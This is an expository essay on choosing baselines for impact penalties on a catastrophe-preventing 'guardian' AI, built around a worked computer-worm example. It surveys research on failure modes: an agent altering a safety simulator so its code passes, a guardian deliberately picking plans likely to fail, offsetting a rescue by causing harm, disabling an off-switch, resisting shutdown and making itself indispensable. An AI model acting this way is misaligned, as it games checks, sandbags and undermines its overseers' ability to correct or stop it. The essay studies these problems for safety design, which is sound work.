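# What a catastrophe-preventing AI's impact should be measured against

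## The guardian's task and the penalty on its impact

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's score in proportion to how much the system changes the world. The idea comes from research on side effects, the damage an AI does while pursuing a goal because nobody told it what to leave alone. The penalty gives the system a reason to avoid large changes, including those its designers didn't foresee. To measure a change, designers compare the actual world with a *baseline*, which can be a state or a course of events. Choosing a baseline is especially hard for an AI whose job is to prevent catastrophes. If the baseline is the world without the AI's action, it includes the catastrophe, so a successful rescue counts as an enormous impact.

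A *guardian AI* is a powerful AI with a mandate to prevent catastrophes but not to run the world otherwise. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) sketched an early system of roughly this kind. His "AI nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would keep dangerous technologies in check while humanity worked out how to make the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, go well. Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that human monitoring will fall further behind. He also thought a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely improve itself without limit. The nanny would have strong inhibitions against rewriting its own goals and against any act that a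 strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would also have to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also considered a nanny that would hold back the Singularity forever.

Goertzel's own proposal gives reasons to limit such a system. His nanny has a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which goes well beyond preventing catastrophes, and another to stop any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. He conceded that nobody can specify those goals precisely. His whole reply to the objection that people might discover a fatal flaw just after starting the system, when they could no longer undo it, was "Oops." LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making a nanny safe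 would require solving most of the problems of building a fully friendly AI, which the nanny was meant to buy time to solve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a narrower guardian, a "Scientist AI" that would judge whether a given question or answer poses an unacceptable risk, but even this one must be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

A loosely worded goal is dangerous when the agent pursuing it is capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an electricity company that rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing periodic safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout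 rises. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would have left the grid about as safe as before. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also prove that, under stated conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of different clusters of similar outcomes, are independent of one another. This is a strong assumption, so the result is better read as a warning about how a catastrophe could happen than as a forecast that one will.

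### The penalty and its three parts

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, philosophers at Oxford, wanted a safeguard that would not depend on listing everything an AI must leave alone. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and a rule against that would leave the next loophole open. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed to restrict the total amount of change instead:

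utility = task reward − weight × impact

The AI's overall objective is *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* measures how well it does its task, *R* measures how much it changes the world, and *μ* is the penalty weight, which sets how heavily impact counts against the task. *u* has an upper limit, and a score near that limit is fairly easy to reach, while *R* has no upper limit. Otherwise, a large enough success could outweigh any amount of damage.

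Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate how the subtraction separates intended effects from side effects. A robot crossing a room could save a few seconds by walking through a vase, but the penalty for breaking it outweighs that small gain, so the robot goes round. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. The robot does this without a specific rule about vases or eggs. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the formula. It scores an action by its outcome minus a weight times its rate of harm, and measures the harm against a reference action.

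Anyone who writes such a penalty has to choose a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats these three choices separately.

The *deviation measure* is the rule that turns the difference between the actual world and the baseline into a number. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, on the theory that no AI could seize great power without disturbing some of them. Later measures, such as relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, depend on which states or goals remain within the AI's reach. A crude measure can itself cause harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for every kilogram of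 waste it releases. The AI may then choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces more waste but is harmless.

If the penalty's weight is too low, it doesn't restrain the AI, and if it is too high, the AI does nothing. *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties in the training of AI agents, reports an extreme case in which agents received a penalty but no reward for the task, and success fell to zero in every training run. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that designers could safely start with a very high weight and lower it until the AI begins to be useful. The AI might do nothing through a million small reductions, and the next one might take it straight past useful behaviour into dangerous behaviour.

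### What a baseline is for

People eat, buildings age and other machines run whether or not an AI acts. A penalty on all change would penalize the AI for these events, which would give it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that takes a person's food away because eaten food can't be used in any later task. Researchers call it *interference* when an AI stops changes that people or nature would have brought about. A well-chosen baseline removes the reason to interfere by filtering out changes that the AI did not cause. If the food also disappears in the baseline, the AI receives no penalty when the person eats it.

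Five candidates for the baseline recur in what follows.

- The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was at the moment the AI began to operate.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be if the AI had never started, or had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing in place of its latest action only.
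- The *minimal-response baseline* is the outcome of the least intrusive action that brings the danger below a stated tolerance.
- The *competent-institution baseline* is the outcome that a capable human body, such as an emergency agency, would have produced against the same threat.

Both inaction baselines usually rely on a *null action*, the action that designers define as "doing nothing".

Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues take it to represent "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action". The default may be bad, but the agent did not cause it and so should not be penalized for it. Lindner and colleagues hold that the baseline should be a safe policy, under which the AI harms neither its surroundings nor itself. They suggest that experts might design such a policy when doing nothing is unsafe, but warn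 that this takes time and will not always be feasible. The minimal-response and competent-institution baselines fit this second view, since each describes conduct that people might approve of.

The disagreement hardly matters for a cleaning robot. If the robot stands still, the house stays as it was, which already suits the people who live there. Lindner and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify penalizing large changes in general. People have already arranged most of their surroundings to their liking, so the penalty is a rough stand-in for what they want. A car on a motorway is a harder case, because a driving system that does nothing will probably crash.

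A guardian's case is harder still. In its default world, somebody else or nature causes a catastrophe. The filter works as intended, so the guardian is not penalized for a disaster it did not start. But averting the disaster moves the world far from the baseline, and the penalty counts that movement as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein saw this problem in their own proposal. If a single low-impact AI is asked to aim a laser at an asteroid on course for Earth, the low-impact requirement will stop it from deflecting the asteroid.

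The no-AI world can still be a useful standard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the value of the world with no agent in it to separate beneficial results from detrimental ones, and by that standard a guardian that averts a disaster is beneficial. A plain impact penalty measures only how far a result is from the no-AI world, not whether it is better or worse, so it penalizes a rescue and a disaster of the same size equally.

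Lowering the penalty's weight until the rescue is worth the penalty isn't enough, because a single weight multiplies every kind of impact. The guardian would also be penalized less for each needless change it makes along the way. Exempting anything the guardian does to prevent harm isn't enough either, because it could then restrain anyone it suspected. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss an AI that considers restraining a person because its model predicts that the person might commit a crime. They count this as a high-impact act of debatable value, the kind a cautious AI should avoid.

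### The worm case

This invented example uses fixed numbers to compare the baselines on equal terms. A worm, a program that spreads itself, is moving through computer networks and will cut the power to 40 million households. A guardian AI has detected it in time to act. The state of the world is a pair of numbers, the millions of households without power and the millions of computers the guardian has altered. Before the attack, the state is (0, 0).

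The guardian can stand by, mount a narrow defence that alters 1 million computers, mount a wide defence that alters 30 million, or take lasting control of 300 million, which leaves the worm almost no computers to run on. If a defence fails, the outage happens anyway and the alterations remain.

| Option | State if it works | Chance that it works | State if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing by | no defence: (40, 0) | – | – |
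| Narrow defence | (0, 1) | 90% | (40, 1) |
| Wide defence | (0, 30) | 97% | (40, 30) |
| Lasting takeover | (0, 300) | 99.9% | (40, 300) |

The deviation measure is the sum of the absolute differences between two states, and the penalty weight is 1. Measured against the state (40, 0), for example, a successful narrow defence has an impact of 41, and 40 of those points come from households that kept their electricity.

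The measure is deliberately crude. It counts a household without power the same as an altered computer, and it does not distinguish a small repair to a machine from permanent control of it. A real penalty would need a better measure. The advantage of holding the measure and the weight fixed is that any difference in the results must come from the baseline.

The options also show why a penalty is necessary. A guardian whose only goal is to keep the power on will choose the takeover, because its 99.9% is the highest figure of any option. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues mentions a related problem with lower stakes, in which an agent has to remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily.

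Every baseline must pass two tests. It must score a proportionate defence better than standing by, and it must still penalize any impact the defence did not need. The takeover clearly has such impact, since it touches 270 million more computers than the wide defence but lowers the chance of failure by less than three more percentage points. The wide defence is a less clear case. It alters 29 million more computers than the narrow one and cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 3%. Whether it needed those computers depends on how much risk people will accept of a blackout affecting 40 million households.

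## Arguments about the world without the guardian

The starting-state baseline suits a guardian AI in one respect. The catastrophe hasn't happened at switch-on, so it would be a large departure from the baseline, and preventing it keeps the penalty low. In the worm case, standing by leaves the world 40 points from where it started, while a successful narrow defence leaves it 1 point away.

But every other change is also a departure from the starting state. As Krakovna and colleagues explain, the starting state works well as a baseline where the AI is the only source of change. Where there are other sources, it encourages the AI to interfere with them, which becomes more serious as the AI becomes more powerful. A guardian that can defeat a worm could also keep a new government from taking office, and doing so would lower its penalty. Naiff and Goel set this baseline aside because "this level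 of stagnation does not seem desirable in the real world". *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) rejects it on similar grounds.

The result also depends on when the designers start the system. Suppose they switch the guardian on late, after the worm has cut the power to 10 million households. The starting state then includes those blackouts, so restoring the electricity counts as impact. The starting state also becomes outdated. After ten years of service, the guardian's penalty would be lowest if the world were the same as it was ten years earlier.

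### The formula for an AI that never started

The inaction baseline removes this reason to interfere. Armstrong and Levinstein made that baseline precise by imagining an AI that starts only if a signal passes along a wire, which runs through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. *X* is the event that the signal gets through and the AI switches on, and ¬*X* ("not *X*") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The designers can be almost certain of *X*, but ¬*X* must have a small chance of happening so that it makes sense to ask how probable any given future would be with the AI off.

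They then describe the world by a long list of values, *V*, with one entry for each of the variables they want to track. Two worlds with the same list count as the same world, so differences in the positions of single atoms drop out. The penalty is

*R* = max |*P*(*V* | *X*) − *P*(*V* | ¬*X*)|

*P*(*V* | *X*) is the probability of a list of values if the AI is on, and *P*(*V* | ¬*X*) is the probability of the same list if it is off. The bars around the difference between them mean that its sign is ignored, and "max" selects the list with the largest difference. *R* is 0 if the AI does not change the probability of any list, and it cannot exceed 1.

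In the worm case, suppose the list has a single entry, which records whether the 40 million households lose power. The blackout is certain without the guardian, so the penalty *R* equals the probability that the defence prevents it. *R* is 0.9 for the narrow defence, which leaves a 10% chance of a blackout, 0.97 for the wide defence, and 0.999 for the takeover.

No penalty weight can correct this. Suppose the guardian earns 10 points for keeping the power on, and *μ* is the penalty weight. Its expected score is (10 − *μ*) times the chance of success. The takeover scores best at any weight below 10, and standing by scores best at any weight above 10, so the narrow defence never scores best. This is a small example of the sudden jump from useless to dangerous that Armstrong and Levinstein feared adjusting the weight could cause.

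A more detailed list doesn't help. If a second entry records how many computers the guardian has altered, *R* is 1, its maximum, for all three defences, because a blackout with no altered computers is certain without the guardian and impossible with it. The takeover then has the same penalty as the narrow defence. But with billions of entries, the probability spreads over so many lists that each one is extremely unlikely, and the gap between two tiny probabilities is tiny however different the two worlds are. Armstrong and Levinstein mention "softer" versions of the maximum, and a working penalty would probably need one.

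They also propose other deviation measures. One is how much evidence an ideal observer, perhaps 50 years later, would need to tell whether the AI had ever been on. Another is how much turning the AI on changes the prospects for each goal in a large set. A guardian that saved the Earth from an asteroid would have a high impact on both measures. The difficulty comes from the baseline, which is why the single AI in their laser example leaves the asteroid alone. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents simple test environments for learning agents, warns more generally that the inaction baseline is easy to specify but "problematic when the default outcome of inaction is undesirable".

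It isn't obvious what the world without the guardian contains. Armstrong and Levinstein mean a world in which the AI never started, whereas later researchers usually mean one in which it started and did nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that these can differ, because an AI's presence may affect its surroundings. For a guardian the difference could be large. If an attacker gives up after learning that a guardian exists, the absence of the attack is part of the guardian's impact only under the never-started baseline. People in the never-started world would probably also try again to switch the AI on, and if they succeeded, the AI would prevent the catastrophe in the baseline too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest designing the AI to leave such attempts out of its calculation.

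### How a rescue goes wrong

In Arbital's *Low impact*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a low-impact AI whose task is to avert a disaster. The AI carries out one decisive act that lowers the chance of another AI turning the Earth into paperclips, the field's standard example of a badly chosen goal. If the act succeeds, many galaxies escape the same fate, which is a vast impact. Yudkowsky foresees three possible failures: the intended effect may be so large that it outweighs everything else in the impact measure, the AI may choose a plan because it is less likely to work, or it may carry out the plan and then restore the danger to its earlier level.

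The two-entry list above is an example of swamping. Once the rescue has pushed the measure to its maximum, further changes add nothing to the penalty, and the AI behaves as if it had none. Yudkowsky describes the same effect in chaotic systems such as the weather. Any action will rearrange the atmosphere within a year or so, so if the measure counts every moved molecule, causing a hurricane deliberately has no more impact than causing a breeze by accident. Lindner and colleagues describe the opposite result in similar environments. If even ordinary actions have an enormous impact, the AI does nothing unless the designers weight the penalty so lightly that it no longer prevents real damage.

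The one-entry list gives a defence with a 90% chance of success a lower penalty than one with a 97% chance, so the guardian prefers plans that are more likely to fail. It might leave a known gap in its defence or start defending a little too late. This would look like incompetence from outside, so it would be harder to detect than a refusal.

The third failure is offsetting. A successful rescue makes the world differ from the inaction baseline, and the AI can reduce its penalty by undoing that difference. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been. In a smaller example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent saves a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. A guardian could collect its reward for stopping the worm and then cut the power itself a day later.

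Some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between undoing the consequences of a task, which defeats its purpose, and undoing the steps that led up to it. The guardian does the useful kind if it removes its alterations from 1 million computers once the worm is eliminated. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds, because both bring the world closer to what it would have been if the guardian had not acted. The harmful kind gets worse the later it happens. Naiff and Goel point out that people make decisions that depend on a change, so reversing it long afterwards can do severe harm. Ten years after a rescue, nearly everything in the survivors' lives departs from the baseline.

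Rescuing people can also bring back the incentive to interfere with them. People whose electricity stays on do things they would not have done without power, and the penalty counts these as effects of the guardian. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that edits its own programmers so that they do exactly what they would have done had it stayed idle. The inaction baseline protects other people's choices only as long as the AI hasn't influenced them, and a guardian influences the choices of everyone it rescues.

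In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggested allowing all offsetting but rewarding the AI for as long as its task remains complete, so that it would never gain by undoing the result. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections that all apply to a guardian. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI ignore side effects. Second, many tasks, including keeping the world safe, have no clear point of completion. Third, an AI that earns reward for every day of success has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down.

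### Attempts to exempt the rescue

The most direct fix is to exempt the consequences of a completed task from the penalty. Yudkowsky thinks this exempts too much. If the task is to paint every car pink, the owners' surprise is a consequence of completing it. If the paint is made of self-replicating machines, the machines' spread across the planet is also a consequence. People can tell the two apart because they mind only the spread, but an impact penalty was supposed to work without a list of what people mind.

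Yudkowsky considers whether an impact measure could exempt a task's typical consequences and count only unusually large ones. The owner noticing a newly painted car would be exempt, because most ways of painting it lead to that, while destroying the world would count, because few do. But somebody who asks an AI to shut down a nuclear plant wants it to prevent a release of radioactivity, however much shutdowns typically release. More modestly, the AI could use the measure to sort a plan's effects by size and ask the operators about the largest. That could work against an asteroid that is years away, but a worm may leave no time to ask.

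Armstrong and Levinstein propose to exempt a channel. The AI sends a message, *O*, and a second device would send a random message if the AI were off, so that the same message is possible in both cases. The penalty then compares only worlds in which people receive that message:

*R* = max |*P*(*V* | *X*, *O*) − *P*(*V* | ¬*X*, *O*)|

The message's own effects now appear on both sides and cancel out. Anything else the AI does, such as copying itself to other machines, still counts. Armstrong and Levinstein say that this doesn't make the message safe. If the guardian's output is software for people to install, the formula exempts a patch that blocks the worm, but also one that gives the guardian permanent control of every computer it reaches. The repair permits a forceful defence, but people still have to find whatever else the message contains.

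The repair that comes closest to passing both tests compares the actual world only with worlds in which things went well without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein's example is investment advice. If people's fortune grows tenfold within a year, they announce that the advice was good. This announcement, *A*, replaces *O* in the formula, so the world in which the AI made people rich must resemble the world in which they got rich by luck. For a guardian, *A* could be an announcement that the power stayed on, and the baseline would be a world in which the danger passed by itself. A narrow defence would change little compared with that world, while a takeover would change a great deal.

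The comparison works only if the same outcome is reasonably likely without the AI. In the investment example, a random choice among 1,000 stocks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the best one, and Armstrong and Levinstein treat that as usable. A lucky pick is improbable, but it leads to an ordinary world. In the worm case as it stands, the power never stays on without the guardian, so there is nothing to compare with.

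Very unlikely escapes from the catastrophe can be worse than no escapes at all. Suppose that without the guardian, the worm would fail in one case in 1,000 because of a bug in its code, and in ten cases in 1,000 because another attacker had already shut the networks down. Ten out of every eleven comparison worlds would then have no working networks, and the guardian would get a lower penalty for making the real world look like them. The repair works best when the danger might well have passed without a catastrophe anyway, which is when people least need a guardian.

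Armstrong and Levinstein's own proposal for the asteroid is to divide the work between two AIs. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser, and Bob supplies the vertical one. Alice is penalized only for her impact in worlds where Bob is off, and Bob only for his impact in worlds where Alice is off. If Bob is off, the laser will miss no matter what Alice does, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. The same holds for Bob. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid. Neither has any reason to add something dangerous to its answer.

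This works only while neither AI can see the other. If they are robots that move around, each has to act as though something in plain view were not there, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. This is a serious limit for a guardian, whose work is largely watching what is going on. The method also has a gap if the AIs can build helpers. Alice could build a machine that does nothing if Bob is off and starts a nuclear war if Bob is on. This machine has a low impact under Alice's penalty, and Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such designs.

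Armstrong returned to the problem in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. In this version, each AI may define its helper's goals only with variables whose probabilities change by less than a factor of 100 when the other AI switches on. The asteroid is no longer certain to hit the Earth, and a well-aimed laser cuts the chance of a hit by a factor of ten. The limit also applies to the chance of a miss, so the asteroid must already have had at least about a 1% chance of missing. This repair, too, works only for a disaster that might not have happened anyway. The same limit would let a helper make a nuclear war almost 100 times as likely, a problem raised in the comments on the post. Armstrong wrote, "I'm not sure the idea is sound, at least not yet".

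A second AI can also defeat the penalty by accident. Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with noticing that this can happen when two AIs have the same task and each would do it if the other failed. Each calculates that almost the same things would happen without it, so each finds its own impact close to zero. A guardian with a backup could therefore defend against the worm with almost no penalty. It could also take over 300 million computers with almost no penalty if the backup would have done the same, and it might build the backup to avoid the penalty.

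### Penalizing only what makes things worse

These repairs keep a penalty on change and try to exempt the rescue from it. Another approach penalizes a guardian only for leaving the world worse than it would have been without the guardian. Relative reachability, the deviation measure of Krakovna and colleagues, already penalizes only reductions in what the AI can reach. For every possible state of the world, it compares how easily the AI could reach that state from the baseline and from the actual world. If the baseline is a ruined world, the AI could reach few other states from it, so almost nothing the guardian does counts as a reduction. After a takeover, the guardian could probably reach more states than before, and its penalty would stay near zero.

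Marklund and colleagues compare outcomes by their value to people, and their *baseline value*, *V*∅, is the expected value of the world without the AI. *Orthogonal value*, *V*⊥, is the expected value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want. In the building game Minecraft, a world of randomly chosen blocks would be an example. An AI's performance *V* is catastrophic to degree *η*, a number from 0 to 1, if

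*V* ≤ *ηV*⊥ + (1 − *η*)*V*∅

The threshold moves from the baseline value at *η* = 0 to the orthogonal value at *η* = 1. The degree *η* measures how much the AI has undone of what human activity had achieved and would have gone on to achieve. In one example, on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an AI that brings the value down to 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half.

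The definition is meaningful only if *V*∅ is greater than *V*⊥. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases and describe the exceptions as contrived. A guardian's world could be a real exception, because a severe enough catastrophe would remove most of the difference between the two values. But Marklund and colleagues offer the definition as a way to judge how well an AI has done, not as a limit on what a guardian may do.

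Using the world without the guardian as a limit would permit a great deal. Suppose an ordinary future is worth 7.8, as on the grid, and a catastrophe would reduce it to 0. One guardian averts the catastrophe and leaves a future worth 7. Another averts it by taking permanent control of everything and leaves a future worth 1. Both pass, because the world without a guardian is worth 0. If value is measured on a single scale, any outcome less bad than the catastrophe is therefore acceptable under this limit.

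The definition averages over everything the designers are unsure of before they deploy the AI. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the baseline value is about 7.72. A guardian that takes control immediately, whether or not there is a threat, leaves a future worth 1 and fails. It would pass only if the chance of a catastrophe were above roughly 87%. A guardian that takes control only when a real catastrophe is coming leaves a future worth about 7.73 on average, so it passes. Averaging therefore protects people from a takeover based on mere suspicion, but it still allows excessive force in a real emergency.

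The same thing happens in the worm case. If the penalty covers only harm beyond the 40 points of the blackout, neither a successful narrow defence nor a successful wide one is penalised, although the wide one alters 29 million more computers. The takeover alters 300 million and exceeds the allowance, but it would fall within the allowance if the worm threatened 400 million households. The allowance grows with the threat, even when the force needed to stop it stays the same.

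Alex Turner, an AI researcher, proposed a stricter one-sided test called *non-obstruction* in 2020. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) turned it into a formal definition, which starts with a set of goals people might have and how they would behave if they had each one. For every goal in the set, the expected result with the AI running must be at least as good as the result of shutting it down. The test is meant to check whether people would still be in control if they changed their minds.

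Because non-obstruction covers many goals, it still rules out some actions when a catastrophe is partial. The takeover fails because somebody whose computer and electricity the worm would have spared does worse under it than under the blackout. But the narrow defence also fails if the owner of even one of its 1 million computers wants nobody to touch the machine, and any defence obstructs the worm's author. Designers can leave the author's goals out of the set and tolerate small losses, but they have to decide which goals and losses matter without help from the comparison with the world without the guardian.

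If everyone would die without the guardian, comparing against that outcome gives no protection against a takeover, because no goal that depends on living people does worse under one. Designers could limit the comparison to the first month, which would exclude distant disasters from the baseline. The guardian could then no longer use a danger decades away to justify taking control today, but it could still use a worm that strikes this afternoon.

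Comparing with shutdown also lets an AI pass by making itself indispensable, because the shutdown comes after the AI has already acted. A guardian might replace the power grid's ordinary controls with its own, and shutting it down would then cause a blackout. Carey and Everitt prove that non-obstruction, for changes of mind that leave people as watchful as before, amounts to two conditions. The AI must shut down when people tell it to, and it must make sure that they give the order whenever letting it continue would be worse. Neither condition prevents dependence, so Carey and Everitt add a third, *caution*, which requires that the expected value after a shutdown be at least zero. They prove that an AI meeting all three conditions has an expected value to people that is not negative.

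Someone has to choose the neutral level that zero stands for. If zero is ordinary life, a guardian fails whenever a worm is coming that people can't stop alone, even if the guardian has done nothing to make them dependent on it. To pass, it would have to leave people with defences that keep working after they switch it off, such as a finished patch they can install themselves. If zero is the blackout, the guardian passes almost automatically.

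## Arguments about doing nothing at each step

Under the inaction baseline, a guardian that has stopped the worm can lower its penalty by cutting the power itself. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove such incentives. This baseline replaces only the AI's latest action with doing nothing, so its earlier actions remain part of the comparison.

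Suppose the world is in state *s* and the AI takes action *a*. Let *s*(*a*) be the state that follows, and let *s*(∅) be the state that would have followed the null action, ∅. The penalty for that step is

penalty = *μ* × *d*(*s*(*a*), *s*(∅))

where *d* is the deviation measure and *μ* is the penalty weight. The next step starts from *s*(*a*), so both states in the next comparison already contain the effects of *a*. If the AI does nothing, the two states are the same and the penalty is zero, at least in a world without randomness.

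In the worm case, a successful narrow defence still incurs its penalty of 41. Once the worm is gone, the power stays on whether or not the guardian does anything more, and the default is (0, 1). Leaving the power on then adds no penalty, while cutting it would add 40 points. As Krakovna and colleagues explain, the agent incurs the penalty for a change only once, at the step that also brings the reward, so it gains nothing by reversing the change later. In their small test worlds, agents with this baseline rescued a vase and did not put it back.

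The guardian also has no reason to control the people it has rescued, because whatever they do with their electricity tomorrow is part of tomorrow's default. Turner and colleagues intended this, because they wanted a baseline that allows for how people respond to the AI's actions.

The stepwise baseline also has a practical advantage, described by Vika (Victoria Krakovna's online name) in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). It depends only on the previous state, not on the path that led to it. After a guardian has served for ten years, the inaction baseline would require simulating those ten years without it, while the stepwise baseline requires only a forecast from the present.

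The stepwise baseline changes what the guardian has reason to do after a rescue, but it does not reduce the penalty for attempting one. The reward must still outweigh that penalty.

### Forecasting delayed effects

The simplest version of the baseline misses any harm that takes time to happen. In Vika's example, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is in the air and still intact, so little has changed. By the time it hits the ground, it would break whatever the agent did at the latest step, so the baseline also contains a broken vase and the agent never incurs a penalty.

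The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given moment on. The designers compare a forecast in which the agent drops the vase and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent incurs the penalty when it lets go.

Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later moment, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues add up the whole forecast. They define the *rollout value* of a state as

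*RV* = (1 − *γ*) × (*V*₀ + *γV*₁ + *γ*²*V*₂ + …)

where *V*ₖ is the value of the state after *k* steps of doing nothing, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Suppose *V* is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken, and *γ* is 0.9. If the vase breaks after three steps, dropping it lowers the rollout value from 1 to 0.27, a loss of 0.73. If it breaks after 30 steps, the loss is only 0.04. A guardian with this penalty would take little account of slow damage unless the designers set *γ* very close to 1.

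Turner and colleagues use an off-switch example to show how much a forecast can matter. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the deviation measure tracks how much reward it could collect by staying on. With *γ* = 0.996, the value they use in their experiments, disabling the switch at once makes staying on worth 250. Doing nothing for one step makes it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. Without a forecast, the penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore 1. With a forecast in which the agent keeps doing nothing, inaction leads to shutdown, and the penalty becomes 250.

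The forecast must also be long enough to include the effects that matter. Naiff and Goel consider letting the AI choose a plan for a fixed period and comparing it with doing nothing throughout that period. This brings back offsetting within the period and leaves later harm unpenalized. They still think it may be a good compromise, because undoing a temporary change soon afterwards is often right.

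### Paying for a harm in advance

The forecast also creates a problem, because the agent is penalized for a delayed harm when it sets the harm in motion and afterwards has no reason to prevent it. Vika illustrates this with an agent that has to go to the shop. In Lindner and colleagues' version, the wind will blow through an open front door and knock over a vase.

The agent begins indoors, with the door closed. If it opens the door and then does nothing, the vase will break, so opening the door immediately incurs the penalty for a broken vase. At the next step, the default is that the door stays open and the vase breaks. Leaving for the shop matches that default and adds no penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but it wouldn't remove the penalty the agent has already incurred.

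The same thing happens with higher stakes when an agent drives a car along a straight road from A to B. The agent earns its reward by reaching B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent acts. A red light and a pedestrian crossing the road are ahead. Vika labels the states *s*₀ to *s*₅.

| Step | What the agent does | What happens if it does nothing | Penalty |
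|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ to *s*₁ | Accelerates away from A | The car stays at A and the pedestrian lives | Full penalty for the death in the forecast |
| *s*₁ to *s*₂ and *s*₃ | Runs the red light and hits the pedestrian | The same | None |
| *s*₁ to *s*₄ | Stops at the light | The car hits the pedestrian | Probably a penalty for stopping |
| *s*₄ to *s*₅ | Accelerates again once the road is clear | The car stays at the light | Little or none |

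Suppose the pedestrian's death counts for 100 points and the agent earns 150 for reaching B. Running the light scores 150 − 100 = 50. If the deviation measure penalizes all change, the agent loses another 100 points for stopping, because it saves somebody who would have died by default, and its total is −50. If the measure doesn't count improvements, stopping and running the light both score 50, so the agent has no reason to prefer stopping. Under the inaction baseline, by contrast, the car never left A and the pedestrian is alive, so stopping brings the world closer to the baseline.

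A guardian would face this situation whenever it did something temporary. Suppose it disconnects a hospital from the internet to keep the worm out and plans to reconnect it an hour later. In the forecast, the guardian does nothing after the disconnection, so the hospital stays offline. The guardian therefore incurs the penalty for a permanent disconnection, and reconnecting the hospital later is a departure from the default.

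Lindner and colleagues object to such forecasts because they don't let the agent finish what it began. If the agent jumps, for example, the forecast assumes it won't prepare to land. They suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead. The guardian would then be penalized only for disconnecting the hospital for an hour. But this forecast is reliable only if the guardian keeps to its plan. If it later decides to leave the hospital offline, the new plan also determines the default, so the guardian isn't penalized for changing its mind.

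### Three ways to restore good offsetting

Vika prefers the solution from her 2020 paper with colleagues, which is to go back to the inaction baseline and reward every state in which the task stays done. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door and stop at the light. For the reward, the designers might give 1 point for each step at which the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues' three objections, about side effects, tasks without an end and resistance to shutdown, apply here too.

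Her other suggestion is to use the inaction baseline but restart it from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward for its task. Until the driver reaches B, its actions are compared with a world in which the car never left A, so it should stop at the light. Once the agent has saved the vase, the baseline includes a safe vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. Vika notes that this works only if rewards are rare and the designers don't add small rewards for partial progress. This baseline also still needs forecasts at each reset to catch delayed effects.

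The timing of a guardian's reward would matter a great deal. If the reward arrives as soon as the worm is defeated, the million altered computers become part of the new baseline before the guardian has restored them. If it arrives only after a clean-up, the guardian has a reason to restore them first. If the guardian earns a reward for every safe day, the baseline resets daily and works much like the stepwise baseline.

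Lindner and colleagues suggest using a map of causes and effects to separate good offsetting from bad. The agent would be allowed to undo any effect except those the map shows to result from reaching its goal. They propose this only for tasks with a definite goal state and say extending it to other tasks is an open problem.

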